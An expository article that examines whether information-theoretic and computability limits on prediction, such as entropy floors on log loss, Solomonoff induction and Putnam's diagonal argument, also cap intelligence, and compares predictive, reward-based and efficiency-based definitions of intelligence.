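# Limits to prediction and whether they limit intelligence

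## The question and the concepts it needs

In statistics and machine learning, prediction means assigning probabilities to something one has not yet observed. A weather service does this for tomorrow's rain, a doctor for the illness behind a set of symptoms, and a language model for the next word of a text. Researchers in several fields have found limits to how well anyone can predict. Some writers argue that if intelligence rests on prediction, these limits also limit intelligence. The argument comes up mostly in debates over how capable artificial intelligence could become, where Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, and others have used versions of it to dispute forecasts of runaway growth in AI capabilities.

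### The argument

Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Acting intelligently requires prediction.
2. Prediction has a limit.
3. So intelligence has a limit.

The premises do not quite establish the conclusion, because premise 1 can be read in two ways. It could mean only that an agent that predicts nothing cannot act intelligently. An agent whose prediction is capped could then still become more intelligent in other ways, just as cooks keep improving even though cooking requires heat and every oven has a maximum temperature. The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that, beyond some point, an agent can become more intelligent only by predicting better. This claim is much stronger, and evidence for the weaker one does not support it.

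Even if the strong reading holds, it is compatible with almost any forecast about real systems, because a limit can exist without constraining them. The speed of light limits how fast a car can go, but cars are far too slow for it to matter. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that the limits to prediction are real but points out that humans may be far from them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) grants that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, but lists several lower ceilings that might stop growth earlier, including the energy of a single star, the physics of silicon chips and the shortcomings of the neural network design. A system could stall at any of these before reaching a limit on prediction.

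### Predicting what an action would cause

The predictions that matter most to an agent are about what would happen if it took a given action. In an example that Sotala's paper takes from research on expertise, a firefighter who has to lift someone out of a difficult spot imagines attaching the harness in various places and considers whether each would put dangerous force on the body. The firefighter then acts on one of these predictions and never learns whether the others were right. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which an agent builds a predictive model of an unknown quantity from data, then chooses an action by using the model to reason over the quantity's possible values.

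The agent needs the probability of an outcome if it takes a particular action in its situation. This differs from the probability of the outcome in cases where people happened to take that action. Patients on the strongest drug may die more often than others only because doctors give it to the sickest. A predictor trained on hospital records could forecast those deaths very well and still give bad advice about whom to treat.

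### Log loss and entropy

To ask whether a predictor can still improve, we need a way to score its predictions. A common choice is log loss, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits to Good in 1952. If the predictor gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, the penalty is −log₂ q, measured in bits. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 2 bits for 25% and 6.6 bits for 1%. It is zero if the predictor was certain of the outcome and infinite if it had given the outcome no chance.

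The unit comes from data compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the penalty is also the smallest number of bits needed to encode the event for someone who has the same predictor, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. Greene tried this on news articles from 2026. The standard tool gzip needed about 3 bits per byte of text, while the language model Qwen3-14B needed 0.6, not counting the very large number of bits needed to send the model itself.

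Average log loss has a floor. Suppose each outcome x occurs with true probability p(x). Shannon defined the entropy of such a source as

H(p) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives Shannon's theorem connecting entropy to compression. The best possible code uses, on average, at least the entropy H(p) in bits per outcome and at most one bit more.

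A predictor that assigns probabilities q(x) instead of the true ones pays Σ p(x) log₂ 1/q(x) on average. That sum splits exactly in two:

Σ p(x) log₂ 1/q(x) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)/q(x)

average log loss = entropy of the source + avoidable error

Statisticians call the avoidable error the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals −Σ p ln(q/p) and is never negative. Since ln t is at most t − 1, the sum Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when q equals p for every outcome. Entropy is therefore the best average any predictor can reach, and a predictor reaches it only by stating the true probabilities.

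Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called the two parts irreducible and reducible loss. They trained networks of increasing size on images, video and other data, fitted a curve made up of a constant plus a shrinking term, and interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data. This interpretation assumes, as they state, that an infinitely large network of their type with unlimited data could match the data exactly. If it could not, the fitted constant would include error that some other kind of predictor could avoid. Strictly, irreducible loss is the lowest average log loss that any kind of predictor could reach with the same information.

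### A coin and a sensor

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who always gives heads a 50% chance has a log loss of 1 bit per toss. One who says 70% loses 0.515 bits on heads and 1.737 on tails, an average of 0.881, which is the entropy of the coin. The difference of 0.119 bits is the first forecaster's avoidable error. Overconfidence is worse than ignorance here, since always saying 90% gives an average loss of 1.103 bits.

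Now suppose the 70% chance of heads has a hidden cause. Before each toss, someone picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 95% of the time and another that does so 45% of the time, and a sensor shows which was picked. A forecaster without the sensor should still say 70%, the average of the two. A forecaster who can read the sensor says 95% or 45%, with an average loss of 0.286 bits on tosses of the first coin and 0.993 bits on tosses of the second, or 0.640 bits overall.

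| Forecaster | Average log loss (bits per toss) | Floor, given the same information | Avoidable error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says 50% | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Always says 90% | 1.103 | 0.881 | 0.222 |
| Always says 70% | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Reads the sensor correctly | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0 |
| Reads the sensor with the labels swapped | 1.774 | 0.640 | 1.134 |

The tosses are the same in every row, but the floor fell from 0.881 to 0.640 because the forecaster could see more. The limit of prediction for this coin therefore depends on what information the forecaster has. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that extra information never raises uncertainty on average, though it can do so on a given occasion. For example, when the sensor shows the 45% coin, the forecaster is less sure of the outcome than before.

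Meteorologists use a slightly different form of the same decomposition, which Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends to every score that rewards honest probabilities. The expected penalty equals the uncertainty of the long-run frequencies, minus resolution (how far the forecasts separate occasions that really differ), plus a reliability term (how far the stated probabilities differ from the frequencies that follow them). The forecaster who reads the sensor correctly has an expected penalty of 0.881 − 0.242 + 0, or 0.640 after rounding. The forecaster with swapped labels has the same resolution, so its extra penalty comes entirely from the reliability term, and correcting the labels would remove it.

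The arithmetic does not rule out a better sensor pushing the floor below 0.640. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) starts from the usual division between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and which no further information removes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. It gives an example of two classes of object that overlap when a predictor has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two. The apparent randomness came from a missing measurement, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the division holds only relative to a given set-up. In 1814 Laplace imagined the extreme case, an intellect that knew every position and force in nature and to which nothing would be uncertain. How much of that knowledge anyone could gather is an empirical question, and a harder one in chaotic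 systems.

The floor also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, observes that many different programs meet the same specification. Nobody can predict exactly which one a programmer will write, down to the variable names, so the loss on the text stays above zero. There is no such floor when any program that passes the tests counts as correct. A limit on predicting text is therefore not necessarily a limit on doing the task the text belongs to, and the strong form of premise 1 needs an argument connecting the two.

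### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy describes a source that produces many outcomes. For a single object, such as a string of digits, mathematicians use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the object and then halts. A short program can print the first million digits of π, so their complexity is small even though they look patternless. A sequence of a million fair coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because very few sequences of that length can be produced by a much shorter program. Changing the programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

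The two measures are close on average. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the expected complexity of a source's outputs is at least the source's entropy, and exceeds it by no more than roughly the length of a program describing the source. A thousand tosses of the 70% coin have an entropy of 881 bits, and their shortest descriptions average a little more than that.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string, which bears on whether anyone could know they had reached a limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger result by Chaitin: every formal system has a threshold, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. We can calculate the floor for the coin because the example gives the true probabilities. With real data, when a predictor stops improving, we can't tell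 from the data alone whether it has found all the structure or missed some.

### Why predictors fall short

A predictor can fall short of perfect accuracy because it has the wrong model, lacks the computation to work out what its information implies, or lacks the information it needs. More intelligence helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

The forecaster with the swapped labels has all the information it needs but uses a wrong model. Its average loss is 1.774 bits a toss, about twice the 0.881 bits it would get by ignoring the sensor and saying 70%. Comparing its forecasts with the results of a few dozen tosses would reveal the mistake. This is the kind of shortfall that more intelligence most clearly fixes, provided the evidence against the model is available and the predictor can consider an alternative. A forecaster that can state only one fixed probability fails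 the second condition, so its average loss will never fall below 0.881 bits, however many tosses it records. *Position* (2025), a position paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that some researchers would count such an error as irreducible because unlimited data does not remove it. But a forecaster without that restriction could avoid the error using the same sensor, so the error is a limit of the design.

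Missing computation is harder to remedy. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string resembling coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output a million, the output's entropy is at most 256 bits, since only the seed is random. A predictor with unlimited time could read the first several hundred bits, try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and almost certainly predict the rest correctly. For predictors whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the problem, Finzi and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable loss, which they call time-bounded entropy, is nearly as large as the output is long. Their proof applies to generators that are secure against all such predictors. Modern cryptography assumes that these generators exist, but nobody has proved it. In many other problems, better algorithms and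 faster hardware do remedy a lack of computation. In chess, for example, the rules fix the value of every position, and stronger players and programs get closer to working it out. The possible gain varies from problem to problem.

More thinking cannot make up for missing information. Majumdar proves a version of this for generative models of any architecture and size: however a model processes its input, its output cannot carry more information about the right answer than the input did. A forecaster without the sensor stays at 0.881 however intelligent it is.

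A predictor that can act can go and get the sensor it lacks. More observations of the kind it already has may not help. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with a hidden fair bit and two places to look. Each observation at the first place is a coin flip unrelated to the bit, while each observation at the second equals the bit. A predictor that trains only at the first place and must forecast the second has a loss of one full bit, whether it has seen ten observations or ten billion. A single observation at the second place reduces that loss to zero. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the predictor can acquire. Intelligence can therefore help with missing information indirectly, through the choice of what to measure and the building of instruments to measure it. It cannot help where the information does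 not yet exist anywhere, or where no instrument within reach could record it.

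## Definitions: is intelligence the ability to predict?

If intelligence is simply the ability to predict, the strong form of premise 1 is true by definition. An agent could then become more intelligent only by predicting better, and any limit on prediction would also limit intelligence. Several authors have proposed this definition or a similar one, but most add a second component in their full definitions, usually some ability to act on the predictions. That component can improve even when prediction does not.

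### The case for prediction

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems. Chen uses a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar confusion over the word "probability" around 1950. Carnap thought it made sense to ask only whether a definition of a vague everyday word is more satisfactory than the alternatives, not whether it is correct. In his view, a good definition should fit most existing uses of the word, be exact, help scientists formulate general laws, and be simple. The fit can be loose. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales and dolphins as fish, although people commonly called them fish, because the narrower category was more useful.

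Chen applies these criteria to six candidates: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Prediction scores well for simplicity and usefulness. Definitions based on reaching goals leave out how an agent reaches them. Prediction helps explain this, because an agent that cannot predict the results of its actions can only act at random. Predictions are also easy to check, and they seem to underlie some of the rival measures. For example, people taking Raven's matrices, a common intelligence test, have to work out which shape completes a pattern.

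*Assessment of cognitive characteristics in intelligent systems and predictive ability* (Kubryak, Kovalchuk and Bagdasaryan, 2022) makes a similar point with an Indian folk tale. Three learned Brahmins use their knowledge to revive a dead lion. Their uneducated guide warns them against it and is the only one to escape.

All of this supports the weak form of premise 1, that intelligence needs prediction. Chen's objections count against the strong form. If two people both predict rain but only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent under a purely predictive definition, because they predicted equally well. The definition would also make a weather forecasting system intelligent, which few people believe. It also does not easily account for creativity, since coming up with a new idea is different from judging how the idea would turn out.

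Chen therefore amends the definition to "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Benefiting also requires the ability to think of possible actions and judge how good their outcomes would be. Chen accepts that someone who predicts poorly could still be highly intelligent by thinking of more possible actions.

A small calculation shows how much this second part can matter. Suppose the values of possible plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an agent can perfectly predict the value of any plan it thinks of. If it thinks of one plan, it can expect a value of 0.5. If it thinks of two and picks the better one, it can expect 0.67, and with ten it can expect 0.91. Its predictions are perfect in every case, so all of the improvement comes from having more plans to choose from. The gains shrink because no plan is worth more than 1, which is a limit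 on the plans rather than on prediction.

Some defenders of prediction don't make Chen's amendment. In *Intelligence as Accurate Prediction*, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2022) argue that accurate prediction approximates intelligence, and that general intelligence also requires the working memory to separate the patterns in one situation from its details and apply them to another. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, goes further in *What is Intelligence?* (2025) and proposes that prediction and intelligence are the same thing. The book's main evidence is the success of language models. Agüera y Arcas's team had worked on predicting the next word for phone keyboards, and nobody there expected a larger version to hold conversations or explain jokes, but Google's LaMDA model did both in 2021.

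The preface to Agüera y Arcas's book, which Antikythera has put online, defines intelligence as the ability to "model, predict, and influence one's future", so it includes action as well as prediction. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he says that a brain predicts several possible futures, depending on what its owner does, and picks the best one. That choice requires a way to rank futures, which a forecast alone does not provide.

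In a language model, predicting and acting are a single operation. As Agüera y Arcas points out in an interview by Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, the model outputs the words it predicts, and those words become part of the text from which it predicts the next ones. But how well it acts depends on whose behaviour it predicts. A model that perfectly predicts the moves of average chess players will play average chess, and it can't improve by predicting them more accurately. To play better, it would have to predict better players or use its predictions in some other way.

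### The brain as a prediction machine

Agüera y Arcas traces the idea to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s, long before language models. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned brain researcher, revived it for a wide audience in *On Intelligence* (2004), which argues that the neocortex constantly predicts what it will sense next, and that this is the basis of intelligence. The philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston have developed it into a general account of the mind called predictive processing. On this account, higher levels of the brain send predictions down to lower levels, which send back the errors. The brain can then reduce an error by revising its model, or by moving the body so that what it senses matches the prediction. In an example from Chen, someone who has allowed 30 minutes to walk to school notices after 20 that they are only halfway, and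 starts to run.

Friston's version has a formula. Let o be what the agent observes, s the hidden causes of the observation, p the agent's model of the world and q its current guess about the causes. The free energy is

F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln q(s)/p(s|o).

The first term, which Friston calls surprise, is the log loss of the observation, using natural logarithms instead of base 2. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative. Free energy is therefore at least as large as surprise, and an agent that keeps its free energy low keeps its surprise low too.

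The entropy of a source limits how well an agent can predict it only if the agent can't reduce its surprise by changing the source. Someone watching tosses of the 70% coin cannot average a loss of less than 0.881 bits per toss, but someone allowed to place the coin by hand can put it heads up every time and predict the result with no loss.

This freedom leads to the best-known objection to the theory. If living things minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them, yet people and animals do the opposite. Friston, Clark and Christopher Thornton replied in a 2012 paper that surprise depends on what the animal expects, and animals have evolved expectations that a dark room would violate. The darkness would soon stop surprising an animal, but if its model assigns a 99% chance to eating on any given day, each day without food would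 bring 6.6 bits of surprise.

The reply explains why animals leave the room, but only if some of their expectations stay fixed despite the evidence. An animal that simply learned from experience would revise the 99%, and after enough hungry days hunger would no longer surprise it. If an agent keeps an expectation whatever it observes, and acts to make it true, that expectation functions as a goal. Later versions of the theory call such expectations "prior preferences", which is close to calling them goals. In these versions, the agent also favours actions that it expects to resolve uncertainty, which gives it another reason to explore.

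The word "prediction" now covers targets as well as forecasts, though only forecasts should follow the evidence. Using the word for both makes it much easier to believe that all intelligence is prediction, but the floors on log loss apply to forecasts. An argument therefore equivocates if premise 1 uses "prediction" for both and premise 2 uses it only for forecasts. Researchers who develop the biological side of the theory seem to be moving towards control. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) describes intelligent behaviour as adaptive control driven by the reduction of uncertainty.

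*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) considers agents that observe nothing, do nothing and spend eternity listing theorems. It scores them by how far they can get in naming the ordinals, numbers that continue the count past infinity, where each new stretch seems to require a new idea. All these agents would predict their empty surroundings perfectly, yet they get different scores. Alexander compares the measure to an IQ score and does not expect it to capture everything. A defender of prediction could answer that mathematicians predict which statements have proofs. But an agent that predicts this poorly is limited by computation, and more observation would not help it.

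### Reward across many environments

The best-known rival in AI research leaves prediction out of the definition altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the sentence that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. The agent's intelligence is then

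Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Simple environments count for more. One whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of the weight.

An agent usually has to predict to collect reward, but the formula counts only the reward. An example from Legg and Hutter shows the difference. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one, which earns 50 cents a round on average.

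A player who knows these coins are fair has an average log loss of 1.5 bits a round. A player who wrongly thinks each coin lands heads 60% of the time has an average loss of 1.559 bits, but earns just as much because both players guess that one head is the most likely result. A player switches to guessing two heads only if they think the chance of heads is above two thirds. For example, a player who thinks it is 70% guesses two heads and earns 25 cents a round on average.

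| Player (the coins are fair) | Log loss (bits per round) | Average winnings per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the coins are fair, makes the best guess | 1.500 | $0.50 |
| Thinks heads has a 60% chance, makes the best guess by that belief | 1.559 | $0.50 |
| Thinks heads has a 70% chance, makes the best guess by that belief | 1.752 | $0.25 |
| Foresees every toss, guesses at random | 0 | $0.33 |
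| Foresees every toss, makes the best guess | 0 | $1.00 |

The fourth player predicts perfectly but acts at random. It is as intelligent as possible under a purely predictive definition. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, it does no better in this or any other environment than an agent with no idea what is going on. Their definition seems closer to how people use the word "intelligent", although not everyone will agree. If someone else could read the player's forecasts and bet on them, we might well call the pair intelligent but be unsure which of them was responsible. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without any goal could be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would make no practical difference.

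The last row supports the ceiling argument. A player with perfect foresight wins twice as much as the best ordinary player, who can't average more than 50 cents a round, however clever they are. A limit on prediction therefore limits success in a game where the player can only guess, though it wouldn't if the player could touch the coins.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter designed as a theoretical ideal. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) describes it as combining a perfect method for learning what the environment is like with a rule for choosing the best action. So even the ideal agent consists of a predictor and something that uses the predictions. On this definition, intelligence also has a maximum, which the cap on reward guarantees regardless of any limits to prediction.

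*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure purely theoretical and unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The measure also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) notes that choosing one is far from trivial. The choice matters a great deal because an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity. If changing the language changes the complexity by 20 bits, the weight changes by a factor of about a million.

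### Predicting and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give equal weight to two parts of intelligence, predicting what will happen and steering towards chosen outcomes. The stock market does some predicting about the prices of companies. The chess program Stockfish steers the board to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

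They separate prediction from steering because only prediction has an objective standard. They argue that log loss is the only score that rewards honest probabilities and gives the same total whether we treat "grey and wet" as one question or two. Two minds that start from the same information and keep improving will therefore end up with similar forecasts. But they may steer towards different outcomes, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides.

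This difference affects how we can define a ceiling. If good predictors converge, we can speak of a best possible forecast and ask how far a system is from it. For steering, we can ask the same question only after choosing a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think some steering skills are general, just as someone can learn to drive without knowing where they will want to go. Those skills can also improve, and the division between prediction and steering doesn't imply that the improvement depends on better forecasts.

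They also deny that anyone could build a strong predictor that does no steering. To predict the physical world well, a system has to design experiments, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and decide what to think about next. Better steering can therefore improve prediction, as in Young's example of the hidden bit, where predicting the bit depended on looking in the right place.

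### Efficiency, lookup tables and explanation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance, because a system can perform well because of built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. He instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they could not have anticipated, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

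Two learners could then reach the same floor and still differ in intelligence. Both might come to give the coin a 70% chance of heads, one after a hundred tosses and the other after a hundred thousand. Efficiency also has limits. After a hundred tosses, the observed share of heads is still typically off by about five percentage points, and a learner could do much better only with prior knowledge. This is a limit on learning from few examples, and it would exist even if the coin were a perfectly predictable machine whose workings the learner had to discover. The definition may also be incomplete. One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

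These definitions disagree about whether a giant lookup table is intelligent. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by finding each reply in a list that covers every possible exchange. Legg and Hutter would have to call it intelligent. In a companion paper, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they state that their measure puts no restriction on how an agent works inside, so a table scores the same as the agent whose answers it contains. A purely predictive definition would also count the table as intelligent if its entries are accurate. Chollet would credit the table with no intelligence, because it had all of its skill from the start.

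Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system has to work with far less memory, and Agüera y Arcas argues that understanding comes from this constraint. The example in the interview with Crockett is multiplication. A child can memorise the products of single digits, but there are 810,000 multiplications of two three-digit numbers, and learning a method is much easier than memorising them all. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that what matters most about a model is how well it generalises, which a lookup table does badly and a simulation does well. We can test how well a system generalises by giving it cases it has not seen.

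The physicist David Deutsch thinks even a predictor that never failed such a test would be missing something. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but offers no explanations. Given the design of a spaceship, it could predict whether the ship would explode on take-off, but it could not design the ship or tell us how to prevent the explosion. Finding a safe design by feeding the oracle one after another would be impractical, because a design with only 300 yes-or-no choices has about 10⁹⁰ variants. An engineer who understands why the ship explodes can ignore nearly all of them. The oracle lacks something close to what Chen had to add to prediction, a way of coming up with actions worth considering.

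In the thought experiment, we might get explanations from the oracle by asking what drawings and notes a thousand good engineers would produce if they worked on the ship for fifty years. That is an experiment too, so by assumption the oracle can predict the result, and the notes would presumably include explanations. Language models do a modest version of this when they predict what an expert would write. So a good enough predictor may be able to produce explanations. But somebody has to know what to ask, and the oracle has to predict what people who can explain things would write, which is much harder than predicting whether a ship will explode.

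According to Agüera y Arcas, speaking to Crockett, Deutsch also sets a high bar for intelligence, requiring it to produce genuinely new knowledge, such as inventions and proofs. Agüera y Arcas objects that most people would fail this test.

### What a definition can settle

On Carnap's view, nobody can prove that it is wrong to define intelligence as accurate prediction. The argument that intelligence has a ceiling is valid under that definition, but it shows only that accuracy has a maximum. A system at that maximum could still become faster. If it gave the same probabilities in a second instead of a week, its log loss would not change, but it could use them in many situations where a week is too late. People who ask how capable AI could become mostly care about what such a system could do, whether or not the added speed counts as intelligence.

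If we define intelligence by reward or by steering, the strong form of premise 1 becomes a claim about the world. It is true in coin-guessing games and false where an agent can gain by thinking of more plans or by changing what it was trying to predict. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) accepts that smarter people tend to predict better, but questions whether theorists should extend that relationship far beyond human and animal life. A definition can't settle which of these cases science, engineering or politics resembles. For that, we need to know how much more accurate predictions in those fields could become and how useful the improvement would be. Some of the evidence comes from perplexity, a form of log loss that researchers use to track progress in language models, and some from theorems about whether an agent that reaches its goals must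 contain a model of the world.

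## Proofs about the best possible predictor

Mathematicians don't need to build a predictor to study how well anyone could predict. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a method that, with unlimited time and memory, would predict almost as well as any computer program could on any sequence. It is the closest thing theorists have to a best possible predictor, but no computer can run it. Later theorems cover predictors that computers can run and predictors that are part of the world they predict.

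### Solomonoff's predictor

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes one version of the predictor, which is given a sequence of outcomes, such as heads and tails, and assigns a probability to the next one.

1. Take every program that could be generating the sequence. Some print a fixed sequence, and others give each outcome a probability.
2. Give each process a starting weight of 2^(−K), as in Legg and Hutter's measure, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits.
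3. Predict the next outcome by averaging the programs' probabilities according to their weights.
4. After each outcome, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that outcome, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

Here is the calculation for a mixture of only three programs. One prints heads forever, one alternates heads and tails, and one tosses a fair coin. Their assumed lengths are 1, 2 and 2 bits, respectively.

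| Outcomes so far | Weight: always heads | Weight: alternating | Weight: fair coin | Predicted chance of heads next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 |
| Heads | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.643 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.056 |

The first tails eliminates the program that prints only heads. If the sequence keeps alternating, the alternating program has 99.9% of the weight after ten tosses.

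The predictor's log loss on this sequence, added up for ever, never exceeds 2 bits. The alternating program gives the sequence a probability of 1 and starts with a quarter of the weight, so the mixture always gives the sequence a probability of at least a quarter, and −log₂ ¼ is 2. The same reasoning works for any program in the full mixture:

total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of the program + K.

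This holds on every sequence. Now suppose that a computable process really does generate the outcomes. Its own probabilities are then the true ones, so the mixture's total avoidable error is at most K bits on average. A standard inequality turns this into a statement about probabilities. If the true chance of heads is p and the predictor says q, the avoidable error is at least 2(p − q)²/ln 2 bits. Adding up over all predictions gives Solomonoff's bound:

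total expected squared error ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) states this bound as minus half the natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture assigns to the true process.

For a process with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is 347. (*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) counts the error on heads and the error on tails separately, which doubles it to 693.) Over an infinite future, the predictor will on average be off by at least 10 percentage points at most about 35,000 times, and by at least 50 points at most about 1,400 times. Over the first million outcomes, its avoidable error averages at most a thousandth of a bit per outcome. It would learn to give the 70% coin a 70% chance of heads, and from then on would lose only the unavoidable 0.881 bits per toss.

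There is a predictor that gets as close as we like to the lowest error achievable from the information in past outcomes, but the guarantee is strong only for simple processes. If the shortest program for a process has a trillion bits, the bound allows a total squared error of 347 billion, which could be enough to allow for errors in every prediction anyone will ever make about it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the choice of programming language shifts the bound only by a constant.

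The bound on squared error assumes that a computable process generates the outcomes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this a very weak assumption, while Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate, since nature may not be computable. The inequality for log loss holds without this assumption. On any sequence of outcomes, the mixture loses at most K bits more than any computable predictor of complexity K.

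### Why no computer can run it

To calculate the average exactly, a computer would have to identify which programs keep producing output. Some run for ever without printing another outcome, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can identify all such cases. Around 1970 Leonid Levin partly solved this problem by leaving those programs in the average. A computer can then run all the programs side by side, and its estimate of the probability of any sequence only rises towards the correct value.

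But the predicted probability of heads is the probability of the outcomes so far followed by heads, divided by the probability of the outcomes so far. The estimates of both rise at unknown speeds, so their ratio might be 0.9 after a day of computing and 0.2 after a year. The ratio eventually settles, but nobody can tell when. Sterkenburg proves that no other procedure can approach the predictions steadily from below either.

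In practice, someone would have to stop the computation and use the current estimate. If they use a fixed rule to decide when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor without Solomonoff's guarantee. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this is a problem for defenders of the method, because no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found the underlying reason in 1963.

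### Every computable predictor fails somewhere

Putnam was criticising Carnap, who wanted a formal logic for learning from evidence. Putnam thought such a method should eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate, and that a computer should be able to carry it out. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor predicts badly. Each outcome in the sequence is one to which the predictor, given the earlier outcomes, assigns a probability of 50% or less, so it loses at least 1 bit on every outcome. Another program can predict the sequence perfectly by running the predictor and applying the same rule.

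A predictor might start by expecting heads and then always expect the last outcome to repeat. For this predictor, the recipe gives tails, heads, tails, heads and so on, which is a simple pattern. A predictor that also checks for alternation will learn this sequence, but the recipe will produce a different one that it gets wrong.

The argument also shows that no computable predictor is the best over all computable sequences. Given any predictor, we can mix it half and half with the program that prints its bad sequence. By the inequality for mixtures, the new predictor's total loss on any sequence is at most 1 bit more than the old one's. On the bad sequence, its total loss is at most 1 bit, while the old predictor loses at least 1 bit per outcome. The new predictor has a bad sequence too, so we can repeat the process without end.

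The improvement may be useless, because the bad sequence comes from the predictor's own code and there is no reason to expect the weather or the stock market to follow it. But an opponent with a copy of the code could produce it.

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

No computable predictor can learn every sequence, and Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short one can learn even all the simple sequences. The proof allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor has learned a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake.

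A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses zero learns any sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues with zeros. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n. This follows from Putnam's recipe, which needs only the predictor's code and a few fixed instructions. A predictor with a complexity of 500 bits therefore fails on some sequence whose complexity is not much more than 500 bits.

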